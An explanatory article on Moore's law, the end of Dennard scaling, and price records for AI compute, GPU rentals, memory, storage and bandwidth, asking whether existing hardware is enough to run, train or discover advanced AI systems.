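# Moore's Law, Compute per Dollar and Whether Existing Hardware Is Enough for Advanced AI

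## The question and the terms it needs

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, about every two years for most of the industry's history. It is named after Gordon Moore, who published the first version in 1965 and later co-founded the chip maker Intel. People also use the name loosely for the long fall in the price of computing. That fall matters to artificial intelligence (AI) because, as the statistics publisher Our World in Data notes, much of the recent improvement in AI has come from giving existing kinds of system more computing power, data and internal parameters.

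The first question is whether processing power, memory, storage and bandwidth per dollar will keep improving fast enough to carry AI forward. The second is whether AI needs them to. Existing computers might be able to run, or even train, most of the capabilities people want, in which case a shortage of hardware is not what is holding those capabilities back. Discussion of both questions tends to treat transistor counts, speed and cheapness as one thing, but they diverged after rising together for about forty years.

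### What Moore claimed

An integrated circuit is a single piece of silicon that carries many transistors and other components. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, began with how the cost per component depends on the number of components in a circuit. Adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and package. Past a certain number, however, the cost per component rises again, because more of the finished circuits have defects and must be thrown away. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit.

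Moore wrote that the "complexity for minimum component costs", the number of components per circuit at which each component is cheapest, had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost of a component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level within five years.

Moore had little evidence for his line, which he drew through five points covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The series starts with a single transistor in 1959, and doubling every year from one gives 65,536 by 1975. The points also did not directly track the cheapest circuits. In his *1995 SPIE Speech*, Moore recalled reasoning that the most complex circuit of any year would not be much more complex than the cheapest one, because costs rose so steeply past the minimum.

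Ten years later the annual doubling had roughly held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth into its causes. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together those account for a 640-fold increase, but annual doubling implied a 65,000-fold increase. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called circuit and device cleverness, which meant using more of the surface for working components and less for the gaps and wiring between them. He thought engineers could get at most another factor of four from cleverness, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade, which is the version most people now quote.

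Neither version is a claim about speed, though according to WikiChip, a reference site on chips, the law is often misread as a statement about performance and clock frequency. The popular version also tends to leave out cost. A chip with twice the transistors at twice the cost satisfies "transistors per chip double" but not what Moore wrote in 1965.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A chip's clock sets how fast its circuits switch. Clock speeds rose alongside transistor counts until the early 2000s because of a separate regularity, Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a study of why processors had stopped getting faster, reprints their paper and explains the arithmetic behind it.

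Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor κ, typically about 1.4 per generation. The same area then holds κ² as many transistors, or roughly twice as many. Each one switches κ times faster. The energy of each switch depends on capacitance (the charge needed to change the voltage) multiplied by the square of the voltage, so it falls by κ³. The power that a given area of chip turns into heat is:

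power per unit area = gates per unit area × capacitance per gate × clock rate × voltage²

= κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1

Each generation therefore doubled the number of transistors and raised the clock speed by about 40 per cent, without producing more heat per square millimetre.

Voltage was the term that failed to keep scaling. A transistor switches off by raising an energy barrier against the flow of electrons, and the height of that barrier is its threshold voltage. At any normal temperature, some electrons have enough energy to cross anyway, so the chip leaks current. Cutting the supply voltage without slowing the transistor means cutting the threshold too, and each 100-millivolt cut increases leakage about tenfold, according to the National Research Council. Leakage was negligible when thresholds were near 800 millivolts. By the 90-nanometre manufacturing generation, in the early 2000s,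 it noticeably increased a chip's total power, and voltages almost stopped falling. The blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moores law* (2026) gives a practical minimum supply voltage of around one volt. It adds a second limit, since the insulating layer beneath the transistor's gate leaks significantly when it is less than seven atoms thick.

With a fixed voltage, the last term in the formula becomes 1 and the result becomes κ². Heat per unit area then doubles with each generation if clock speed keeps rising, and increases by 40 per cent if clock speed stays the same. Designers had little room to absorb this because they had already raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rules allowed, and the hottest processors were close to 130 watts, the limit the Council gives for air cooling. Clock speeds levelled off in 2004 according to a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk,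 or in 2007 according to the blog post.

Meanwhile, transistors kept shrinking, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. According to the Council, doubling the transistors in a single processor made it only about 50 per cent faster. Two processors can do twice as much work as one if the task can be split into parts that run at the same time. AI work splits unusually well because most of it consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. This is why the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that carries out many calculations at once, became the main hardware for AI.

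### Compute per dollar

Compute is processing work, usually counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs each second. Compute per dollar, or price-performance, is the processing power a dollar buys or, for rented hardware, the number of operations it pays for. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates it for all the AI chips sold in a quarter by dividing their total performance by the total spent on them, adjusted for inflation.

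The figure depends on precision, the number of bits used to represent each number. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) holds precision at 32 bits, enough for about seven decimal digits. AI systems can often work with 16 bits or fewer, and chips perform more operations per second on these shorter numbers. Epoch's quarterly measure multiplies operations by bits, so a chip that runs twice as fast at half the precision scores no better on it, though another analyst might count that as a doubling of performance.

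Compute per dollar can rise even when transistors do not get cheaper, and the reason is easiest to see as a product:

FLOP/s per dollar = transistors per dollar × FLOP/s per transistor

The Asterisk article cites figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies showing that the cost of a transistor reached its lowest point in 2011 and has risen since. If that is right, the number of transistors per dollar has stopped improving. Engineers can still get more computation from each transistor by giving more of the chip to the arithmetic that AI uses, or by building it for lower precision. Google's third-generation TPU, a chip designed only for machine learning, delivered two to four times the FLOP/s of Nvidia's V100 GPU despite being made with an older, coarser process. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, also credits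 specialised design, along with rising transistor counts and better manufacturing.

Compute can get cheaper even when the price per chip rises. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016, but Epoch puts its performance at roughly 200 times the older chip's, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Part of any chip's price is the seller's margin, so changes in competition can also change compute per dollar, even if the chips stay the same. These performance figures are theoretical peaks, and chips achieve less when they have to wait for data.

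Growth in compute per dollar appears in the literature sometimes as an annual rate and sometimes as a doubling time. If the quantity grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^T. Setting that equal to 2 gives:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 37 per cent a year, the doubling time T is 0.693 / 0.315, or 2.2 years. At 49 per cent, Epoch's estimate for AI chips since 2023, T is 0.693 / 0.399, or 1.7 years. Over a decade, the lower rate multiplies compute per dollar by 23 and the higher rate by 54, so a doubling time half a year shorter more than doubles the total gain.

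### Running, training and discovering

Whether a computer is "enough" for an AI system depends on whether someone wants to use it for research, training or inference. Research comes first and is the work of finding out how to build such a model. Training is building the model from data, and inference is running the finished model.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, illustrates how much more computation it takes to train a model than to run it. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of thumb, a model of this type needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, and about six per parameter for every token it trains on. One token of output takes around 350 billion operations, and training took around 3 × 10²³, as many as producing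 900 billion tokens. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If it achieved 40 per cent of that, within the range of 30 to 75 per cent that Asterisk gives for real training runs, a single H100 would need about 25 years to train GPT-3, and a thousand would need about nine days. Analysts quote the capacity of data centres in H100-equivalents.

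A machine with enough FLOP/s to run a model may not have enough memory to hold it. At 16 bits each, GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes, more than four times what an H100 holds. The processor also has to read the parameters from memory repeatedly as the model writes, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, can limit speed well before arithmetic does. Ordinary computers use DRAM as their working memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks layers of DRAM to give more connections to the processor and costs far more per gigabyte.

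The compute needed for discovery is the hardest to estimate. A team that already has a training recipe can do a single run and skip the failed trials it took to find the recipe. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Stanford researchers made in 2023, shows how much this can save. The Asterisk article reports that it performed similarly to GPT-3 after three hours of training that cost less than $100. But those three hours only fine-tuned a model that Meta had already trained at much greater expense. The fine-tuning used examples that a larger OpenAI model had helped write, and both companies had drawn on years of earlier experiments. Alpaca was also weaker than large models at tasks that need robust reasoning. The $100 figure is reasonable for the last step, but it is almost no use for estimating the cost of developing such a model from scratch.

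Hardware may therefore be enough to run a system but far too little to train it, or enough to train a system whose design is public but too little to have found that design. The training requirement has also risen. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable at a given time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, far faster than compute per dollar.

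### The argument in five premises

People who expect cheap hardware to spread advanced AI widely rely on an argument with five premises, but they seldom state all five.

1. **Compute per dollar has risen.** Price records bear on this: what buyers paid for processors, memory, storage and bandwidth at different dates, and what they got for the money.

2. **It will keep rising for some time.** Here the evidence comes from engineering, physics and the economics of chip factories. Moore's 1975 paper is still a good model of how to use it, since he did not simply extend the line but asked how much each cause of past growth had left to give.

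3. **Cheaper compute becomes capability.** The difficulty lies in separating hardware from everything else that improved at the same time, above all algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given result. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year, and they attribute the fall to economic forces and better algorithms as well as to hardware. Statistical decompositions of this kind bear on the premise, and so do experiments that hold either the hardware or the software fixed.

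4. **Existing hardware already supports most of the capabilities people need.** Several unlike kinds of evidence meet here. Researchers have estimated the computing power of the human brain and compared it with that of chips, and have run modern software on old machines. Others observe which open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, work on consumer hardware, typically a home computer with one gaming GPU. Counts of the chips already installed matter as well, and they feed a debate about "hardware overhang", a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. "Supports" can mean runs, trains or allows someone to discover, and the premise is much bolder in the last sense than in the first.

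5. **So access spreads.** This is the conclusion the other four are there to support. It could come about through cheaper chips in future or through machines people already own, so it does not stand or fall with continued progress in hardware. It does depend on who holds the chips, what they charge for time on them, and whether developers release their models' parameters. Evidence on ownership, rental prices and release policy bears on it, and none of that follows from the price of a transistor.

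## Price records of processing power

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gathered prices and speeds for 253 computing devices, some of them older than the computer, and compared them with a person calculating by hand. A million computations by hand take about 278 hours and cost around $500 in 2006 prices. By 2006 a personal computer did the same work for about $6 × 10⁻¹¹, so the cost had fallen by a factor of seven trillion.

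### Building a series across 150 years

A series this long needs a unit that can measure the performance of both a clerk and a microprocessor. Nordhaus gave a value of one to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. For early machines he used addition times, because nearly every commercial machine before the Second World War could only add. For computers built between the war and about 1975, he used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation had calibrated on real applications. For later machines he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs timed on each computer. He then chained these measures together.

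Small errors at each link could add up over a factor of a trillion, so he checked the result directly. A colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer and found it was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as a person. The chained index gave 4.1 × 10¹¹. These figures for plain arithmetic agree closely, but benchmarks of everyday software agree less well. For the same 30 computers from 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar grew 46 per cent a year on one set of tests and 27 per cent on another.

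To estimate the cost of a computation, Nordhaus assumed that each machine cost 10 per cent of its price a year in interest and 10 per cent in depreciation, and that it ran for 2,000 hours a year. A $1,000 computer therefore costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, before operating costs. The cost per computation is the hourly cost divided by the number of computations the machine performs in an hour.

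Nordhaus reports growth as natural logarithms, which are easy to mistake for ordinary percentages. At a logarithmic rate r, a dollar buys e^r times as much computing after one year. His 37 per cent a year for 1945 to 1980 therefore means that computing per dollar grew by 45 per cent a year, and his 64 per cent for the years after 1980 means that it grew by 90 per cent. Before the mid-1940s, the gains were no faster than those of the economy as a whole. Growth was uneven even in the electronic era, at about 24 per cent a year between 1975 and 1985 and about 110 per cent a year in the following decade. He could not explain the slowdown between 1975 and 1985.

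Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued the work to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. They report rates as base-10 logarithms, converted to percentages here. Averaged over four benchmarks, computing per dollar rose about 57 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005, 23 per cent a year over the next decade and only 3 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022. The slowdown after 2005 is consistent with clock speeds no longer rising. From 2015 to 2022, computing per dollar still rose 10 to 12 per cent a year on benchmarks that count how many tasks a machine finishes in a given time, which reward chips with several processors. But on one of the two benchmarks that time a single task, the cost of computing rose over the same period.

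Coyle and Hampton estimate that GPUs improved faster, by about 39 per cent a year from 2006 to 2015 and 21 per cent a year after that. How fast computing as a whole got cheaper depends on the share assumed to have moved to GPUs, and they had no good data on that share. The combined gain after 2015 was about 4 per cent a year if GPUs made up 5 per cent of use by the end of the period, and about 21 per cent if they made up half.

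### AI chips since 2023

For AI chips, sales estimates now supply the missing weights. Epoch AI combines 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and calculates for each quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units of chip i sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units of chip i sold)

This is an average of the chips' individual figures, weighted by spending on each. Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number. In constant 2025 dollars, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ of these bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters grows by 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent.

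Compute per dollar grew unevenly. It rose about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 and then nearly doubled every year, as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of chips Nvidia introduced in 2024. Comparing only the first and last quarters of the data gives growth of about 40 per cent a year, which is lower than the fitted rate because the first quarter lies well above the fitted line. Nearly a third of the spending in the first quarter went to a mix of chips, including Google's, that delivered more compute per dollar than Nvidia's.

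Epoch's quarterly figures also show that the gain came more from newer chips than from cheaper H100s. The H100 became only about 25 per cent better value over the three years, as its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation reduced the real cost further. The GB300, a later Blackwell chip, offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. It accounted for no spending at the start of 2025 and for more than half, $32 billion out of $60 billion, in the last quarter. In 2024 the average was lowered by the H20, which Nvidia designed for export under American restrictions and which offered about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. The H20 accounted for a tenth of all spending in the second quarter of that year, and without it the average would have been about 8 per cent higher.

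Nvidia's prices include its high profit margin, but for Google and Amazon, which have built chips mainly to use themselves or rent out, Epoch counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, though an outside buyer would probably have to pay more and so get less per dollar. The effect on the average is modest, because the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together accounted for 5 per cent of spending in the last quarter of 2025 and supplied about 11 per cent of the performance.

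The series also excludes the servers, networking and electricity that a buyer needs besides the chips, and their costs may not fall at the same rate. Nordhaus had the same problem with personal computers. In late 2005, Dell charged $809 for a machine whose Intel processor cost $218. Epoch gives each chip except the H100 a single price for the whole period, so the series misses discounts and price rises after launch.

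### Two decades of Nvidia GPUs

A three-year record covers little more than one change of chip generation. For a first estimate over a longer period, Nvidia's GB300 delivers 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, a gain of 49 per cent a year over nine years. This matches Epoch's trend since 2023 partly by luck, since the rate depends heavily on which two chips are compared.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected specifications for 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025, and fitted an exponential trend to each characteristic. Peak 16-bit performance grew 62 per cent a year, while launch prices grew 15 per cent. They report that 16-bit performance per dollar grew 41 per cent a year, which matches those two rates (1.62 / 1.15 = 1.41), and that 32-bit performance per dollar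 grew 31 per cent a year. They had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the price analysis, because Nvidia seldom publishes prices for its best chips and large customers negotiate their own.

Restricting the sample to the fastest GPU of each year lowers the measured growth in performance per dollar by two or three percentage points. The fastest chips improved more quickly than the rest, but their prices also rose more quickly, at 23 per cent a year.

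The table below puts these estimates on one scale, as the yearly increase in what a dollar buys.

| Source | Hardware and period | Measure of performance | Prices | Increase a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computers, 1945–1980 | Standard tasks | Constant dollars | 45% |
| Nordhaus | Computers, after 1980 | Standard tasks | Constant dollars | 90% |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2015–2022 | Benchmark programs | Constant dollars | 3% |
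| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 2015–2022 | 32-bit peak | Constant dollars | 21% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit peak | Launch prices, not adjusted | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit peak | Launch prices, not adjusted | 31% |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | Peak operations × bits | Constant dollars | 49% |

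The estimates differ partly because they use different weights. Del Sozzo and colleagues count each GPU model once, however many units Nvidia sold, while Epoch weights them by spending. When buyers move quickly to a new generation, as they did in 2025, Epoch's series jumps while the other barely changes.

Inflation has a smaller effect. Adjusting for it raises the prices of older chips in today's money, which makes measured progress faster. Epoch's 49 per cent would be 45 per cent without the adjustment. If general inflation averaged 2.5 per cent a year, the 41 per cent for Nvidia's GPUs would become about 44 per cent in constant dollars.

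Analysts also disagree about which price index to use. Our World in Data chose consumer prices, which reflect what else the same money could have bought. Epoch AI has adjusted an earlier series with a producer price index for the data industry. That series also assigned each GPU an eighth of the price of a complete eight-GPU server, so its prices include the rest of the server and are not directly comparable with those in a series that covers chips alone.

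### Lower precision and specialised circuits

The largest source of disagreement is how to treat the changes Nvidia made for AI. Before 2016 its GPUs had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for those chips. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in one go. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while a first-generation Tensor Core performs 64 of each. Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to Tensor Core speeds as soon as a chip has them, on the grounds that the two kinds of circuit compete for space on the chip.

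Epoch's earlier work treated the two separately and covered about 170 devices from many makers. In that work, 16-bit performance grew by 36 per cent a year, far below 62 per cent, and Epoch AI estimated that cost-effectiveness improved by 30 per cent a year. Both choices are valid. Someone training a language model benefits from Tensor Cores and should count that gain, but someone projecting the trend forward should consider how often a gain of that kind can recur.

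Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reports that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit Tensor Cores multiplied performance by about ten across 47 AI chips. A tenfold gain spread over the 18 years from 2007 to 2025 is about 14 per cent a year. By a rough calculation, removing that gain lowers the growth rate from 41 per cent a year to about 24 per cent.

The gap is wider on the newest chips. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the design behind the GB300, at 8 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit operations per second. Its 16-bit Tensor Core speed is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵, assuming the usual half of the 8-bit speed in Nvidia's specifications. Removing this 28-fold difference would leave a gain of about 17 per cent a year. On these assumptions, lower precision and specialised circuits account for between about a third and a little over half of the compounded gain.

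Work that cannot use these circuits has benefited much less. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per dollar on GPUs with few 64-bit units rose only 4.9 per cent a year, a rate that takes 14 years to double it.

Epoch now multiplies operations by bits, which removes most of the effect of precision, but halving the bits sometimes more than doubles the speed. Nvidia lists the B300, another Blackwell Ultra GPU, at 4,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, about three times as many. The P100's speed was 19 trillion at 16 bits. Measured in bit-operations, the B300 is about 118 times as fast as the P100 at 8 bits and 184 times as fast at 4 bits. Only the second figure is near the roughly 200-fold gain in performance that Epoch reports for the GB300, so the 37-fold gain in performance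 per dollar appears to assume 4-bit arithmetic and to apply only to buyers whose models tolerate it. At 8 bits the gain would be about 21-fold, or 41 per cent a year.

Comparing chips at different precisions without correcting for the difference produces the much faster trend known as Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The law has no single agreed version. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives it as a doubling of GPU performance every 1.08 years. In 2024 Nvidia claimed a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, or 138 per cent a year. Nvidia compared the P100 at 16 bits with the Blackwell B200 at 4 bits, and counted a further doubling for sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros when at least half the numbers in a grid are zero.

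Del Sozzo and colleagues object that number lengths cannot keep shrinking, so the trend is a bad guide to the future. By the usual rule, going from 16 bits to 4 gives a fourfold gain, and sparsity gives a twofold gain. Removing both reduces the thousandfold gain to about 130-fold, or 84 per cent a year. Huang's law also leaves out price, so it would be of little use for predicting compute per dollar even if it continued.

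### Renting the same chip for more

Most people who use AI chips do not buy them. They rent them by the hour, usually from a large cloud company such as Amazon or from a smaller specialist, and rental prices have recently moved against them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from a semiconductor research firm, reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The H100 had not changed. At a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second it performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so:

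October 2025: 3.6 × 10¹⁸ / $1.70 = 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar

March 2026: 3.6 × 10¹⁸ / $2.35 = 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar

Prices rose over five months, so a dollar bought 28 per cent less computing at the end. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023. The most recent range, for April 2026, is $2.10 to $2.70, so the rise reversed about half of the longer decline before it.

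The contract prices come from a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. Such surveys matter because advertised prices can fail to reflect a shortage. Providers of on-demand GPUs, which customers can rent without a commitment, tend to keep the same price until too many machines are idle or none are left. SemiAnalysis' broader index, which gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies, only fell from $2.84 to $2.80 between October and March, while on-demand H100s sold out.

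Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices advertised by 75 providers. Its median for an H100 later in the year, in November 2026, was $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 with a reservation. At $3.92, a dollar buys about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. The listings exclude negotiated deals, which account for most of the market, so they don't show that contract prices rose by two-thirds after March. An undated figure from SemiAnalysis' own index is much lower, at $2.82.

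The price of computing can rise even as chips improve, because the number of chips available to rent is nearly fixed over a few months. When demand grows faster than deliveries, the price rises until some customers give up. SemiAnalysis attributes the new demand to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to image and video generators, and to companies running open-weight models. A jump in memory prices made new servers more expensive at the same time, and some operators postponed or cancelled purchases. Others rushed to secure hardware before prices rose further, which tightened supply even more.

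New chips normally lower the rental price of old ones. If a B300 does 2.25 times the work of an H100 at 16 bits, nobody should pay more for an H100 than the B300's price divided by 2.25. This limit holds only if customers can get a B300, and only 10 per cent of B300 listings in November showed confirmed availability. The median price of a reserved B300 in those listings was $5.02 an hour, which would put the limit at $2.23, yet the median for a reserved H100 was $3.26. The two medians come from different sets of providers, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is what one would expect if renters could not switch freely. On demand, the B300 cost $9.32 an hour and delivered slightly fewer 16-bit operations per dollar than the H100.

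Chip owners keep the difference. An H100 that cost $26,000 earns back its purchase price in about 21 months of continuous rental at $1.70 an hour, or about 15 months at $2.35, excluding the costs of the server, electricity and building. Competition can lower prices for renters. Coyle and Hampton found that Amazon's UK cloud prices, adjusted for performance, fell fastest around late 2013, when a competitor entered the market.

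In early 2026, SemiAnalysis thought GPU rents were more likely to rise than fall, and argued that customers who earn five to ten times what they spend on AI will accept much higher prices. The firm arranges GPU rentals and sells data about them, so it knows the market well but also has a financial interest in it, which makes its price data better evidence than its forecast.

### Extending the trend

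Past price trends can be very poor guides to future prices, as the CPU record shows. Someone who in 2005 extended the previous five years' growth to 2022 would have expected a dollar to buy about 2,000 times as much CPU computing, but on Coyle and Hampton's figures it bought about ten times as much. Buyers whose work could move to GPUs gained about 70-fold between 2006 and 2022, still a small fraction of what the old trend implied. Prices up to 2005 gave no sign that heat was about to stop the rise in clock speeds, or that chips built for video games would take over part of the work.

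Epoch's confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent growth a year already implies anything from a 5-fold to a 13-fold gain over five years. The interval reflects only the scatter of twelve quarters around a fitted line. It is valid for later years only if whatever drove the growth in those quarters continues, so it does not cover a change in those causes.

Price records also don't distinguish between causes of improvement that can continue for different lengths of time. Compute per dollar can rise because engineers fit more arithmetic onto a chip, customers accept lower-precision numbers, or Nvidia cuts its margin. A margin can fall only to zero, and a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers happens once.

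## Price records of memory, storage and bandwidth

Running an AI model takes memory and memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic. Memory and bandwidth per dollar have both grown much more slowly than arithmetic per dollar, and memory prices rose sharply in 2026.

### Why writing text depends on memory bandwidth

A language model first reads the prompt, processing all its tokens at the same time, so it can use each parameter it fetches from memory for many tokens. It then writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and the processor has to read the parameters again for each token. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that arithmetic often limits the first stage and memory limits the second. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Qwen3 moves about 100 times as much data per operation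 when writing the answer as when reading the prompt.

Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters and stores each one in 4 bits, or half a byte:

size of model = 30 × 10⁹ × 0.5 bytes = 15 GB

maximum speed = 1,000 GB/s ÷ 15 GB = 67 tokens per second

The 1,000 GB/s is roughly the memory bandwidth of a fast gaming GPU. Generating 67 tokens a second takes 4 × 10¹² operations per second, at two operations per parameter for each token, so a chip capable of 10¹⁴ would be idle about 96 per cent of the time. A faster processor would not raise the maximum token rate, but doubling the bandwidth or halving the number of bits per parameter would double it.

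The same calculation shows why ordinary processors generate tokens so slowly. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) puts a modern CPU at about 10¹² operations per second and 50 GB/s of memory bandwidth. That CPU can do enough arithmetic for about 17 tokens a second from the example model, but its memory bandwidth limits it to three. Some models use a design called mixture of experts, which reads only a few sections of the model for each token. This reduces the data read per token, but the whole model still has to be in memory.

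Real systems run more slowly than their memory bandwidth would allow. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs, with one user at a time. The L4, a cheaper chip with slower memory, reached between 35 and 81 per cent of the speed its bandwidth would allow, while the H100 reached only 19 to 31 per cent. The H100 therefore spent most of its time on something other than moving data at full speed, so a single user who pays for faster memory may gain less than the increase in bandwidth suggests.

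When a chip serves many users at once, it can read each parameter once and use it for everyone's next token. In the example, one user needs 4 operations for each byte read, while the chip can perform 100 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. Serving 25 users would therefore use all of the chip's computing capacity. Total output could then reach about 1,700 tokens a second, with each user still getting up to 67, so a busy provider can produce text more cheaply than someone running the same model alone.

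Sharing has a limit too, because for every token the chip must also read a separate record of that user's conversation, called the KV cache. This record grows with the length of the conversation. *SLIM* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that reading these records becomes the main bottleneck when a chip serves many users. Training, like the reading stage, processes many tokens together, so bandwidth mainly limits running models.

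### DRAM, flash and hard disks

The longest price record is for DRAM. John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, collected prices from 1957 to 2018, and AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* converted them to 2020 dollars. The price fell by about 36 per cent a year over the whole period, or tenfold every five years, but by only 15 per cent a year from 2010 onwards. A second series, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, shows a fall of 12 per cent a year since 2010, although AI Impacts did not check the source of that firm's data.

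A plausible physical cause of the slowdown is that DRAM chip capacity is growing more slowly. According to Ma and Patterson, it used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten years. Retail prices had stopped falling even before the shortage of 2026. In August 2025, Greenspun (2025) noted in *Memory prices flat for 18 months* that they were still roughly at their 2023 levels.

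Flash memory, used in solid-state drives, keeps its contents when the power is off. It has a much sparser price record. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which continues McCallum's work, has only four approximate flash prices between 2010 and 2016, and from then on tracks the cheapest consumer drive on Amazon each month. These data are too limited to date a slowdown with any confidence. Ma and Patterson report that flash capacity still doubles every three years, or about 26 per cent a year, but a chip that holds more does not necessarily cost less per gigabyte.

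Hard disk prices show a clearer slowdown, though the sources are weaker. The Mary Sue's *The Cost of a Gigabyte Over the Years* reproduces a table by Ivan Smith in which a gigabyte of storage costs $300,000 in 1981, $10 in 2000 and 10 cents in 2010. The price fell fastest between 1994 and 2000, by a factor of 100. HumanProgress' *Vastly Cheaper Computation* lists an 8-terabyte drive at $199.27 in late 2018, which works out to 2.5 cents a gigabyte, although it gives the cost as 1.9 cents. On either figure, the price fell by less than 20 per cent a year after 2010, compared with about 40 per cent a year before. One drive and a table of round numbers are enough to show that the decline slowed, but not exactly when.

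Cheap storage is too slow to replace working memory. Ma and Patterson list a flash card that holds 4,096 GB but reads only 4 GB a second. A computer would take nearly four seconds per token if it had to read the whole 15 GB example model from that card each time.

### Network capacity

The best-known trend in network capacity is Nielsen's law, named after the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen. It holds that a high-end home user's connection speed grows by 50 per cent a year. CircleID's *Nielsen's Law of Internet Bandwidth* (2019) notes that this rate gives a 57-fold increase over a decade. The law describes speed, not the price of a given amount of capacity. The trend may also be near its end. The trade news site Telecompetitor describes a forecast that the growth will not continue, although the law has held for the fastest cable service since 1983.

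Wholesale prices are a better measure of cost. Internet providers and large websites pay carriers a monthly price per megabit per second (Mbps) for "transit", which connects them to the rest of the internet. DrPeering's *Internet Transit Pricing Historical And Projected* lists a US price of $1,200 in 1998 and $5 in 2010, a decline of 37 per cent a year. Its table continues to 63 cents in 2015, but the later figures are projections.

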